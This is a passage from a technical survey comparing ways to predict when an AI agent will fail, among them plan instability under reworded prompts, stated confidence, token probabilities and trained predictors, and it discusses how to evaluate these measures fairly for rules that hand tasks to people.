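- remove the positions, speeds, accelerations or lane details of the vehicles (four changes);
- remove the worked examples;
- add noise to the sensor readings;
- shuffle the order of the details.

At least one type of sensor data has to remain, which gives 15 combinations of sensors. The driving style, examples, noise and order each have two settings, so there are $15 \times 2^4 = 240$ prompt settings. The researchers picked 20 traffic scenarios that differed as much as possible and froze each at a single moment. They sampled five actions from the model under each setting they tested. Testing every setting in every scenario would have taken 24,000 responses per model.

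The opponent's reward was the increase in "undesirability" after each change. One version measured how widely the five actions were spread, using normalised Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_a \frac{C_a}{5}\log\frac{C_a}{5},$$

where $C_a$ is the number of times the model chose action $a$. Five identical actions score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.31, and five different actions score 1. Another version used the simulator's own reward for driving fast without crashing.

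With the entropy version and the most thorough search, Llama 3.2 3B chose at least three different actions in 61% of the settings visited, Dolphin 3.0 8B in 53%, and Qwen 3.0 8B in 24%. These are small models by current standards. In one scenario where another car merged close by, Qwen switched between merging left and slowing down, while in another it slowed down under every setting.

Searches limited to about a quarter of the settings gave similar percentages, which Chakraborty and colleagues take as a sign that a partial search is enough. That seems fair for describing a model's general behaviour. But a random quarter of the settings would probably give about the same percentages, so this result doesn't show that tree search is good at finding unstable settings.

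The spread of actions also isn't strictly plan instability. If a setting involves neither noise nor shuffling, all five prompts are identical, and any disagreement is repeat-run variation (the first driving tests used a temperature of 0.7). Some of the changes can alter the right action. A driver told to be aggressive should sometimes accelerate where a cautious one wouldn't, and a driver who can't see other cars' speeds has good reason to slow down.

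### Predicting instability in new situations

Chakraborty and colleagues then used the stored results to warn of instability in new traffic situations. The method finds the tested scenario whose description is most similar to the current one and looks up the five prompt settings under which the model's actions varied least. If the actions stored for those settings still vary too much, the method predicts that the model will be unstable in the current situation. To check the prediction, the researchers ran the model in the new situation under the same five settings and counted it as unstable if it chose three or more different actions.

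The table gives each model's AUROC and, in brackets, the share of stable situations that the method wrongly flagged. Both partial searches covered about a quarter of the settings. The deep search allowed up to seven changes in a row and the shallow search up to five.

| Model | Full search | Deep partial search | Shallow partial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 (20%) | 0.45 (100%) | 0.88 (17%) |
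| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 0.56 (40%) | 0.73 (9%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| Qwen 3.0 8B | 0.85 (11%) | 0.69 (13%) | 0.73 (25%) |

Qwen's results are the most encouraging, but there is no consistent pattern, and the counts behind the table are small. Llama was unstable in 82% to 91% of the situations. Its percentages are consistent with a test of only 33 situations, of which three to six were stable, so a false alarm rate of 100% may mean three false alarms. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because each search selects its own five settings, and these also determine which situations count as unstable. For Qwen, the share of situations counted as unstable ranged from 31% to 58%.

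Most importantly for a deferral rule, the method predicts instability rather than failure. A model counts as stable if it steers into another car under all five settings, and as unstable if it switches between three safe actions.

A separate experiment suggests that this difference matters in practice. The researchers let Qwen drive for ten episodes with prompt settings chosen to make its actions more or less varied, and found no clear difference in driving reward. When they instead chose settings by the simulator's reward, they could produce high immediate rewards, but also high-speed crashes. A high reward for the next action therefore doesn't reliably indicate a safe journey. A company that wants to predict failures has to label its test runs by their final results, as in the subscription example.

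Chakraborty and colleagues suggest using their results to decide when to defer. If a model acts randomly without speed data, they recommend either switching to a safer controller, such as a human driver, or retraining the model to be more cautious. The first option is a rule like "date missing and two matches", and a car can check it as soon as the sensor fails.

If the company uses an adaptive search, it shouldn't read failure rates directly from the results, because the search is designed to find failures. In one of Huang and colleagues' searches, which began from a test of general knowledge, Grok 4.1 Fast got 47% of the questions wrong. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails on ordinary questions. The search is useful for suggesting conditions, but the company needs fresh runs that the search didn't select to estimate a rule's purity.

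### Conditions nobody tested

The main objection to these methods is that they can't reveal a condition nobody tested. If every test customer writes on their own behalf, PRIM can't discover that the agent mishandles requests from relatives of customers who have died. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method always uses the closest of its 20 scenarios, even when the match is poor and the stored results may be uninformative.

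Drawing test cases from real requests helps, but it works poorly for rare conditions. If a condition occurs in 1% of requests, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it. If the sample does include it, there will usually be only two or three cases, which is too few to define a box.

The usual reply is that the company can update the rule, which is a good answer if mistakes do little harm and come to light quickly. When a relative complains about a cancelled account, the company adds "request on behalf of someone else" to its list of conditions, runs new tests, and repeats the analysis, as robust decision making is supposed to work. This answer is much weaker for an agent that can delete records or send large payments, because the first failure may do serious harm. Some mistakes also take a long time to surface, and a customer whose second subscription was wrongly cancelled may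 not notice for months.

It is also easier to notice when the rule defers too rarely than when it defers too often. If the agent fails outside the box, somebody may complain, and the company can extend the rule. Inside the box, the agent no longer acts alone, so the company doesn't see whether it would have succeeded. A newer model might handle two matches well, and the rule would still defer. To find out, the company can run the agent in a sandbox on some of the deferred requests and compare its plans with what the customer turned out to want.

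The company could add a cutoff to the lookup that Chakraborty and colleagues use, so that the agent defers when no tested scenario is similar enough to the new request. This would catch some untested conditions before they caused harm, but how many depends on the similarity measure. For example, a message from a customer's widow may differ by only a few words from one the customer could have written, and a measure that compares wording could miss the difference.

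## Producing a confidence score and a fair test

Running an agent twelve times to see whether its plan changes takes much more compute than asking how confident it is, which adds only one message. Plan instability is therefore worth measuring only if it predicts failure better than a good confidence score does. Such a score can come from the agent's own statement, the language model's internal probabilities, or a separate predictor trained on past rollouts.

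### Stated confidence

Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each task. The agent first received the full record of its work and a list of things to consider, such as whether it had run into errors and how clear the task was. The researchers argue that most people who use leading models have no practical alternative, because the usual interfaces don't expose the model's internal probabilities.

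Calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On GAIA, the Claude models' confidence came closest to their real success rates, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident. On τ-bench, every model was still severely overconfident.

Stated confidence was less useful for selecting tasks on τ-bench than on GAIA, even though the trend in discrimination favors τ-bench. When the researchers kept only the τ-bench tasks on which an agent was most confident, most agents did no better than on tasks chosen at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, the same selection helped most models a little. The τ-bench results are rough because they come from only 26 tasks, but they suggest that a score can be too weak to use even when its discrimination is trending upward.

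To use the answer to decide whether the agent should defer, the subscription company would have to ask after a dry run or after the agent has proposed a plan.

### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability $p_j$ to each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but long texts then score lower just because they are long. A common correction takes the geometric mean over the $L$ tokens:

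$$c = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\right)^{1/L}.$$

On single questions, this kind of score can do much better than stated confidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner et al., 2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on school maths problems. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, compared with 0.838 for a score based on the probability of the whole answer.

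An agent's confidence scores from each turn also have to be combined into one score for the task. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the tokens of each action, not the reasoning before it, then used the average over all turns, the lowest turn, the first turn or the last turn. For Qwen3.5-9B on telephone-support tasks, the average probability had an AUROC of 0.73. The first turn alone had an AUROC of 0.23, which means that failed tasks usually scored higher than successful ones. No single method worked for every model and type of task, so a company would have to test the choice on its own requests.

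### A predictor trained on whole rollouts

Another approach is to let labelled examples determine which probabilities matter. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this as follows:

1. Run the agent on several hundred tasks, recording the token probabilities at every step and whether the task succeeded.
2. Reduce each rollout to 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it looks like at the first and last steps, and how long the rollout is.
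3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each number $x_k$ a weight $w_k$ and turns the total into a probability of success:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k x_k)}}.$$

A version that sets many of the weights to zero generally worked best. The table compares its AUROC with those of two simpler scores.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Token probability, last step | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
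| Simple facts (SimpleQA) | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.644 |

The predictor was ahead on all three, but it was still far from reliable. It also needs token probabilities, which rules out many of the strongest models. Some of its inputs describe the last step, so it needs a finished rollout, which again means a dry run.

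The predictor can fail on a new kind of task. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a general knowledge test and applied it to the very hard questions, its AUROC was 0.645, about the same as after training on those questions directly, but its calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.504. It still ranked the answers about as well, but its probabilities were useless. When they moved it from simple facts to graduate-level science, the AUROC fell as well, from 0.706 to 0.629.

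### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces a score with the past success rate at that score. In the earlier example of the bug-finding agent, a stated 90% would become 55%.

One method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant. With a constant of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a step function that never falls as the original score rises. It can also turn plan instability into a probability of success, using a function that never rises, because more instability should make success less likely.

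Recalibration doesn't need many labels. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried isotonic regression on rollouts from a question-answering agent in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. With only 25 labelled rollouts, it improved the calibration of stated confidence in about three-quarters of their random splits, and with 200 it almost always did. It didn't improve discrimination at any number of labels. Isotonic regression can create ties in the ranking of tasks, but it can't move one task above another. If an agent is equally confident about its good and bad refunds, recalibration will correct its stated confidence but won't help anyone tell the refunds apart.

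### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated whole

Multiplying an agent's stated confidence at each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task requires an agent to find the right order and then choose the right refund. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent states 50% confidence at each. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that the whole task succeeds.

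Lin and colleagues show that a task's actual success rate could be very different even when the agent's confidence at each step is the same and equally well calibrated. In their example, a coin toss stands for whatever the task's two steps have in common. If both steps succeed only on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds.

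For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is right only if the correlation is zero. The correlation is often positive, since a confusing request can make every step harder. In one set of household tasks, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of the rollouts completed all 20 without an error.

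When agents state their own confidence, however, overconfidence can easily outweigh this effect. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten independent steps but succeeds at each 90% of the time, its stated confidence implies a 60% chance of completing all ten, while the true chance is 35%. When Lin and colleagues chained four questions together, calibration errors rose from 0.16–0.20 on single questions to 0.36–0.53 for the chain. A confidence score for a whole plan should therefore be fitted to the results of whole rollouts.

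### Confidence over a long task

After every step, Lin and colleagues also had the agent estimate the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the step number.

Two of the four models answered the same 300 research questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, with at most six steps per question. The other two did household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, with at most 50 steps per task. Each gap in the table is the average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

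| Model and tasks | Early gap | Late gap | Which ranked outcomes better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −9.6 | +28.6 | No clear difference (AUROC 0.591 for stated confidence, 0.562 for step number) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +24.5 | +60.8 | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −11.7 | +42.0 | Step number (0.755 against 0.533) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | +30.1 | +83.2 | Step number (0.768 against 0.293) |

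Stated confidence was clearly better at ranking for only one of the four models, Gemini, and even for Gemini it was much worse calibrated than the baseline. Gemini's late gap is also based on only 13 estimates, because most of its rollouts were short.

All four agents became more overconfident towards the end, and combining the steps can hide this. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 16.6 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth. Recalibrating all the steps together cut its overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed its overconfidence at the late steps. The recalibration treated a stated 80% the same way at every step, and early estimates far outnumbered late ones.

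The step number predicted outcomes well on the household tasks because successful rollouts usually finished early, while failing ones ran towards the step limit. Llama's confidence rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, although few of the rollouts still running by then succeeded. That probably explains much of why its AUROC was only 0.293.

But the step number is of limited use for deferral, because these AUROC values compare estimates from different steps. If the company checks every refund request at the same point, just before payment, the step number is the same for all of them and its AUROC is 0.5. So the result doesn't show that stated confidence would be useless there, but it does suggest asking for it at a fixed point and recalibrating on answers from that point.

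Waiting for confidence to fall during a task also seems risky. In household rollouts that contained an error, the first error came on average a fifth of the way through for Llama and a third of the way through for Qwen. At that step, stated confidence in the chosen action was about 85% for both models, yet only 8% to 10% of those rollouts succeeded. Both models are small, though, and larger ones might detect their errors sooner.

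### Setting up a fair comparison

To compare confidence with plan instability, the company could use several hundred past requests whose right outcome it knows. Every score should predict the same event, such as whether the agent's first plan for the original wording is correct. Bouchard and Chauhan similarly judge every score against the result of one reference rollout, even if calculating the score takes several additional rollouts.

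The scores must also use only information available before the decision. When Bouchard and Chauhan asked a model to assess its own rollout, they cut the record off at the agent's last action so that a customer's reply, such as "thanks, that's fixed", wouldn't reveal the outcome.

The next difficulty is cost. Plan instability uses twelve runs in the company's example, so the other scores should get twelve runs too:

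| Score | Use of the twelve runs |
|---|---|
| Plan instability | Three runs on each of four versions of the request |
| Repeat-run agreement | Twelve runs on the original request, comparing the plans |
| Stated confidence | Twelve runs on the original request, averaging the agent's confidence in its first plan |
| Trained predictor | Twelve runs on the original request, averaging the predictions |

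Each run of the stated-confidence score should assess that same first plan, because confidence in twelve different plans would measure something else. The trained predictor scores only the rollout it is given, so it can't assess the first plan on every run. The company should therefore also test its prediction for the first run alone.

The test should include agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt. If instability across paraphrases predicts failure better than a single statement of confidence, the reason may be the eleven extra runs rather than the rewording. If twelve identical runs predict failure just as well, the company has no reason to write paraphrases. It should also test stated confidence from a single run, which might be the better choice even if it is slightly less accurate, because it costs about a twelfth as much.

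The company should divide the requests into two groups, keeping all versions of a request in the same group. It can use one group to choose a version of each score, train the predictor and recalibrate everything, and save the other for the final test. Choosing score versions after seeing the test results favours methods with more versions. In their summary of average performance, Bouchard and Chauhan took the best score from each family for every combination of model and benchmark. That is a reasonable way to see what a family can do, but it favours families with more scores.

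All the scores should also be recalibrated on the same labelled requests. On the very hard questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues, calibration error was 0.031 for the trained predictor and 0.656 for stated confidence. Much of that gap may come from the labels, because the predictor had learned from labelled examples and stated confidence hadn't been recalibrated. The difference in AUROC, 0.644 against 0.614, is much smaller and better reflects how well the two scores separate successes from failures.

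The company should then split the results by difficulty. Suppose it tests 100 simple requests and 100 complicated ones, and the agent gets 95 of the simple ones and 50 of the complicated ones right. A score that only separates simple requests from complicated ones has an AUROC of 0.78 overall, but 0.5 within each group. The company could get the same result by sorting requests by type. The length of the dry run is another baseline that is easy to compute. Lin and colleagues rightly exclude the final length from their main baseline because nobody knows it while an agent is still working, but the company does know it after a dry run.

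Finally, the test needs enough failures. At the 4.4% failure rate in the earlier subscription example, 450 test requests would contain only about 20 failures, so a small difference between two scores could easily be due to chance. To estimate the uncertainty, the company can resample whole requests, since all the runs of a request share one outcome. It should also repeat the recalibration for each resample. On the HotpotQA questions, repeating the recalibration roughly doubled the width of the uncertainty ranges for the scores that needed fitting.

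### Which measure to use

If people have time to handle only a certain share of requests, the right test is a **risk–coverage curve**. The company ranks the requests from most to least trustworthy and lets the agent keep those at the top. The curve shows how the failure rate among the kept requests (the risk) changes with the share of requests the agent keeps (the coverage).

Suppose the agent fails on 20 of 100 requests. Score A puts ten of the failures at the very bottom and scatters the other ten at random among the remaining 90 requests. Score B has no failures in its top 60, but mixes all 20 failures at random with 20 successes in the bottom 40. The expected failure rates are:

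| Task coverage | Deferring at random | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 11.1% | 0% |

Score B has the higher AUROC, 0.88 against 0.75, but score A is better if people can handle only ten or twenty requests. AUROC summarises the whole ranking, but the company cares about the part near its cutoff. However, the curve counts a small mistake and a disastrous one equally. As Lin and colleagues point out, it also leaves out the consequences of stopping an agent halfway through its work.

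**Expected calibration error** is the right check when the rule itself uses a probability, such as "defer if the chance of success is below 90%". This is the average gap across confidence groups described earlier, here for $N$ requests:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of requests in group $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ is their success rate and $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence. The result depends partly on how many groups the analyst uses. It also shouldn't decide the comparison on its own, because a useless score can have a low calibration error. After recalibration, Llama's confidence on the household tasks had a calibration error below 0.001, the lowest among the four scores tested on that model, but recalibration had made every estimate practically the same, about 11%.

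The **Brier score** is more useful when the cutoff varies, for example because the company wants more certainty before a 2,000-dollar refund than before a 20-dollar one. If $c_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this squared error is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the score rewards both calibration and discrimination. It should be computed after recalibration, as the two agents from the earlier example show. The agent that states 80% every time scores 0.16. The agent that states 60% on its 80 successes and 50% on its 20 failures scores worse, at 0.178. Recalibration turns the 60% into 100% and the 50% into 0%, which lowers the second agent's score to zero. The first agent stays at 0.16, which anyone could match by stating the average success rate for every request.

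## How well instability predicts failure compared with confidence

The studies that compare an agent's consistency with its confidence all run the agent several times on identical prompts, so they test variation between runs, which is related to plan instability but isn't the same thing. No published study appears to have reworded an agent's task, measured how far the plan changes, and checked whether bigger changes predict failure on that task.

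Some studies address part of this question. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) alters users' requests, tool descriptions, tool outputs and running conditions, then traces each failure to the stage where it began. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning stays stable when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses disagreement between a robot's predicted movements as a warning of failure, but it creates the disagreement by slightly altering the model's weights rather than the instructions.

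Repeating a prompt can miss changes in behavior that a perturbation would reveal. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), one type of tool fault moved the agent's most likely action away from a reference action on nine tasks and towards it on three. Yet the entropy of the agent's actions, which measures how widely they spread, captured only a limited part of its response to the faults. An agent can switch firmly from one action to another, so that repeated runs agree with each other both before and after the change. Switching may be the right response to a fault, but an agent could also switch after a harmless rewording.

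### Rewording and repetition on single questions

The closest tests of rewording against repeated sampling use single questions, and their results are mixed. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, rewording gave Llama 2 7B an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the style of rewording, while repeated sampling gave 0.60. With Llama 2 13B, rewording gave 0.57 to 0.71, while repeated sampling gave 0.73. In Cox and colleagues' trivia results, described earlier, rewording did better.

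Temperature may explain some of this. Song and colleagues compared their rewording method with semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. On one set of questions, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.4 increased the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.548 to 0.773, and that of the rewording method from 0.767 to 0.795. The rewording method's lead shrank from about 0.22 to 0.02 as the higher temperature made repeated answers more varied.

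An agent's plan could stay the same across runs even when its answer is wrong. In a small test on 20 questions, Mehta found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence of actions in every run of a question at a temperature of zero. Claude was still wrong 15% of the time and Gemini 25%. Counting distinct action sequences couldn't have separated the right answers from the wrong ones, because the count was one for every question. Rewording the questions might still have changed the plans, so rewording seems most worth testing on agents that run at low temperatures.

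### Agreement and confidence on research questions

In the main experiment, Mehta ran four models on 200 questions, for a total of 8,000 runs at a temperature of 0.7. The agent could search for document titles, retrieve a document, or finish with an answer. The best measure of consistency predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro.

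These figures are somewhat inflated because Mehta chose the best measure for each model after seeing the results. That measure was the spread of final answers for three of the models and the number of different action sequences only for Gemini, so most of this evidence isn't about plans.

Mehta compared agreement with stated confidence on 100 questions, with five runs per question. After each run, Mehta sent another message asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This comparison left out Gemini.

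| Model | Agreement between runs | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

For all three models, agreement predicted failure clearly better than stated confidence, which was close to guessing. If the models failed about as often here as on the full set, each had only about 20 to 25 failures, so the values are rough.

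Mehta also tested a simple deferral rule in which the agent runs three times and answers only if all three answers match. The last column of the table below can be calculated from the other three.

| Model | Success rate on all tasks | Success rate when three runs agree | Task coverage | Share of failures deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 68% |
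| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 38% |

The rule works for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, but it also defers many tasks they would have got right. Llama would defer 46 of every 100 tasks, and a single run would have got about 27 of those right. For Claude and GPT-5, a single run would have got about 70% of the deferred tasks right. The rule is almost useless for Gemini. It defers 35% of tasks and catches 38% of failures, while deferring 35% at random would catch 35%.

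Comparing Gemini's actions gives a very different result. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time on the 122 questions where it used only one or two action sequences in ten runs, and 41.2% of the time on the 66 questions where it used four or more. Acting only on the first group would have given Gemini about the same success rate and task coverage as the three-run rule gave Claude, but would have taken ten runs instead of three. The difference in accuracy between the two groups suggests that Gemini often reached the same wrong answer by different routes, and is the study's best evidence for comparing plans as well as answers.

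The share of runs that agree had an expected calibration error of 0.090 for Llama and between 0.148 and 0.172 for the other three models, so it would need recalibration, as stated confidence does. With few runs, the share is also a poor estimate of how often the agent would agree with itself in the long run. Mehta shows that, with probability $1-\delta$, the error after $k$ independent runs is at most

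$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

With 95% certainty, the measured share of runs that give a particular answer is within 0.78 of the true rate after three runs, 0.43 after ten and 0.30 after twenty. These are worst-case limits and the usual error is smaller, but three matching answers are still weak evidence that an agent is stable on a single task. An agent that gives its most common answer only 70% of the time will give it three times in a row on about a third of attempts.

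Yagubyan suggests checking just the first two tool calls, which takes less compute and catches many differences between runs, but perhaps few failures. In Mehta's data, agreement on actions at the second step predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Bouchard and Chauhan got an AUROC of at most 0.588 when they held an airline conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action. Two different searches can lead to the same document, so an early difference often doesn't matter.

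### How the comparison method changes the winner

Ma and colleagues tested their graph of shared states with Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4-mini. The benchmarks were 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 200 shopping tasks in WebShop and 168 tasks in AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate apps. Each model ran each task ten times with the same prompt. After each run, the agent judged whether it had succeeded and gave a probability. The researchers counted a task as a success if at least half of its runs succeeded.

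The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. The argument and tool-sequence measures are Yagubyan's, and the number of different sequences is Mehta's.

| Score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of shared states | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
| Stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
| Agreement on arguments | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
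| Similarity of tool sequences | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.548 | 0.674 |
| Number of different sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |

Whether consistency predicts failure better than stated confidence depends on how consistency is measured, even when the measures use the same rollouts. Stated confidence was much better than a measure that only counted action sequences. The graph-based measure beat stated confidence on average and in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.664 to 0.660 for Gemma on WebShop. The 95% intervals for the two averages overlap slightly, at 0.79 to 0.84 for graph-based consistency and 0.74 to 0.80 for stated confidence.

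Counting sequences probably fails on AppWorld because rollouts there average 16 to 28 steps, so nearly every one is unique. It has the opposite problem on WebShop, where Ma and colleagues suggest that failed rollouts can look much alike because tasks follow a fixed pattern of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying.

The graph score's excellent result on ALFWorld may partly reflect rollout length. Failed tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones took 15 to 23. Looping lowers the score even when every rollout loops the same way. When Ma and colleagues stopped dividing the score by the total number of actions, it ranked failed tasks above successful ones. Length alone might have predicted failure nearly as well, but they didn't include it in the comparison.

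### Whether differences in arguments matter

Yagubyan scored all 1,140 rollouts, and 77.1% were correct. The rate was 90.2% for combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% for the rest. Agreement on arguments had a correlation of only 0.12 with correctness, which wasn't statistically significant, and Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless.

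In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, Yagubyan's argument measure predicted success better than the tool-sequence measure on ALFWorld and WebShop, and slightly worse on AppWorld. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of arguments, because the argument measure also drops when two runs call different tools at the same step. The graph can compare actions with or without their arguments, so it allows a more direct test. Ignoring arguments lowered the graph's AUROC from 0.930 to 0.879 on ALFWorld, lowered it slightly on WebShop, and raised it slightly on AppWorld.

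Ma and colleagues attribute this to how informative the action names are. On ALFWorld, 41% to 60% of all steps are "go to", with the destination given as an argument. On AppWorld, the agents used 173 to 227 different functions, so the name alone usually shows what they were doing.

Yagubyan's grading may also have made arguments look less important than they are. A rollout failed if it skipped a required tool, and skipping one also tended to lower the tool-sequence similarity. Arguments only had to match certain patterns. In a task about a rescheduled meeting, the email had to go to Alice and mention "3pm". When a user asked for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, any call that listed calendar events was enough. Agreement on arguments was lowest on vague requests like this one, and lenient grading there would weaken any link between that agreement and failure.

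A customer-service agent's refund function is more like "go to", so the company should compare amounts and account numbers exactly but ignore harmless differences such as capital letters.

### Scoring a task or scoring a plan

These measures give each task a single score, but the company has to decide whether to carry out a particular plan. Suppose the agent produces twelve plans, and the first differs completely from the other eleven, which are identical. Only 11 of the 66 pairs differ, so the average distance is 0.17 and the task looks fairly stable. If the company is about to carry out the first plan, the distance between that plan and the others would be a better measure.

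Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind this approach, that a right output is more similar to the other outputs for the same task than a wrong one is. Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between outputs $j$ and $k$. The hypothesis is

$$\operatorname{mean}\{s_{jk} : j \text{ is right},\ k \ne j\} > \operatorname{mean}\{s_{jk} : j \text{ is wrong},\ k \ne j\}.$$

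The pattern was widespread across eight datasets of question answering, summarising and writing database queries. Xiao and colleagues also tested versions of the hypothesis that compare outputs only with right outputs, or compare right outputs with each other and wrong outputs with each other. An operator can't use those versions on a new request, because nobody knows which outputs are right. The version above doesn't need those labels, and the researchers used it to build confidence scores that could outperform similar existing methods. They didn't test agents. The assumption also fails when most runs make the same mistake, because the right plan then differs from the rest.

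A score can have a high AUROC just because it separates hard tasks from easy ones, as in the earlier example of simple and complicated requests. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that more than 99.93% of the comparisons between a success and a failure in repeated-run benchmarks involved different tasks or models. Predictors that used no information from the run in question reached an AUROC of up to 0.945, but were no better than guessing at telling which runs of the same task would fail.

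Recognising hard tasks is still useful for deferral, since the company has to choose which requests to hand over, but it may not require repeated runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.786 on coding tasks from the problem description alone. The company should try something similar on its own requests before running each one twelve times.

### Why the studies disagree about stated confidence

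Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 in Mehta's comparison and 0.63 to 0.89 in the one by Ma and colleagues. The two studies have no models in common, which may explain some of the difference.

The tasks probably matter too. An ALFWorld agent that has used nearly all of its 50 steps without finding the saltshaker has an obvious reason to doubt that it succeeded, but a wrong answer to a research question can look as convincing as a right one. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the same models could judge their own success well on one benchmark and badly on another. They asked each model whether its rollout had succeeded and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on a function-calling benchmark, but 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks.

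The results also depend on how the models are asked for their confidence. When Bouchard and Chauhan had the models state a probability instead, the range on the airline tasks was 0.40 to 0.70. These results are rough because there were only 50 airline tasks and some models had few successes or failures.

Whether instability or confidence predicts failure better can depend on how many runs each signal uses. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 17 sets of single questions. On mathematics, agreement between eight answers had an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.713 for confidence stated once. But when they averaged the stated confidence from eight answers, counting only those that matched the most common answer, the AUROC for confidence rose to 0.814.

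The studies also predict different things. Mehta predicts whether the most common answer is wrong, and Ma and colleagues predict whether at least half of the rollouts succeed. Bouchard and Chauhan predict the result of a single reference rollout, using three more to measure consistency. Predicting a single rollout is closest to what a deferral rule has to do, and agreement has its smallest lead over confidence there.

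Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the average AUROC was 0.705 for comparing actions and 0.691 for self-assessment. This small gap may mean little, because the summary favours types with more scores, and there were four ways of comparing actions but only two forms of self-assessment. Neither type was reliable in every combination. For one model that succeeded on only 5% of the function-calling tasks, two ways of comparing actions had an AUROC of about 0.3, so they usually ranked failures above successes.

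Token probabilities are another alternative to agreement, besides stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compared a score based on them with agreement between sampled function calls. With the temperature or number of samples adjusted, the best agreement measure was at most 0.02 AUROC ahead on requests that the available functions could answer, and 0.02 to 0.07 behind in tests that included irrelevant functions. If a company has access to token probabilities, the extra runs needed to measure agreement may not be worthwhile.

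### Combining agreement with confidence

In Mehta's comparison, combining agreement with stated confidence gave a slightly lower AUROC than agreement alone for every model. Stated confidence performed close to chance, so it added little information, and fitting the combination on 100 questions probably introduced some noise.

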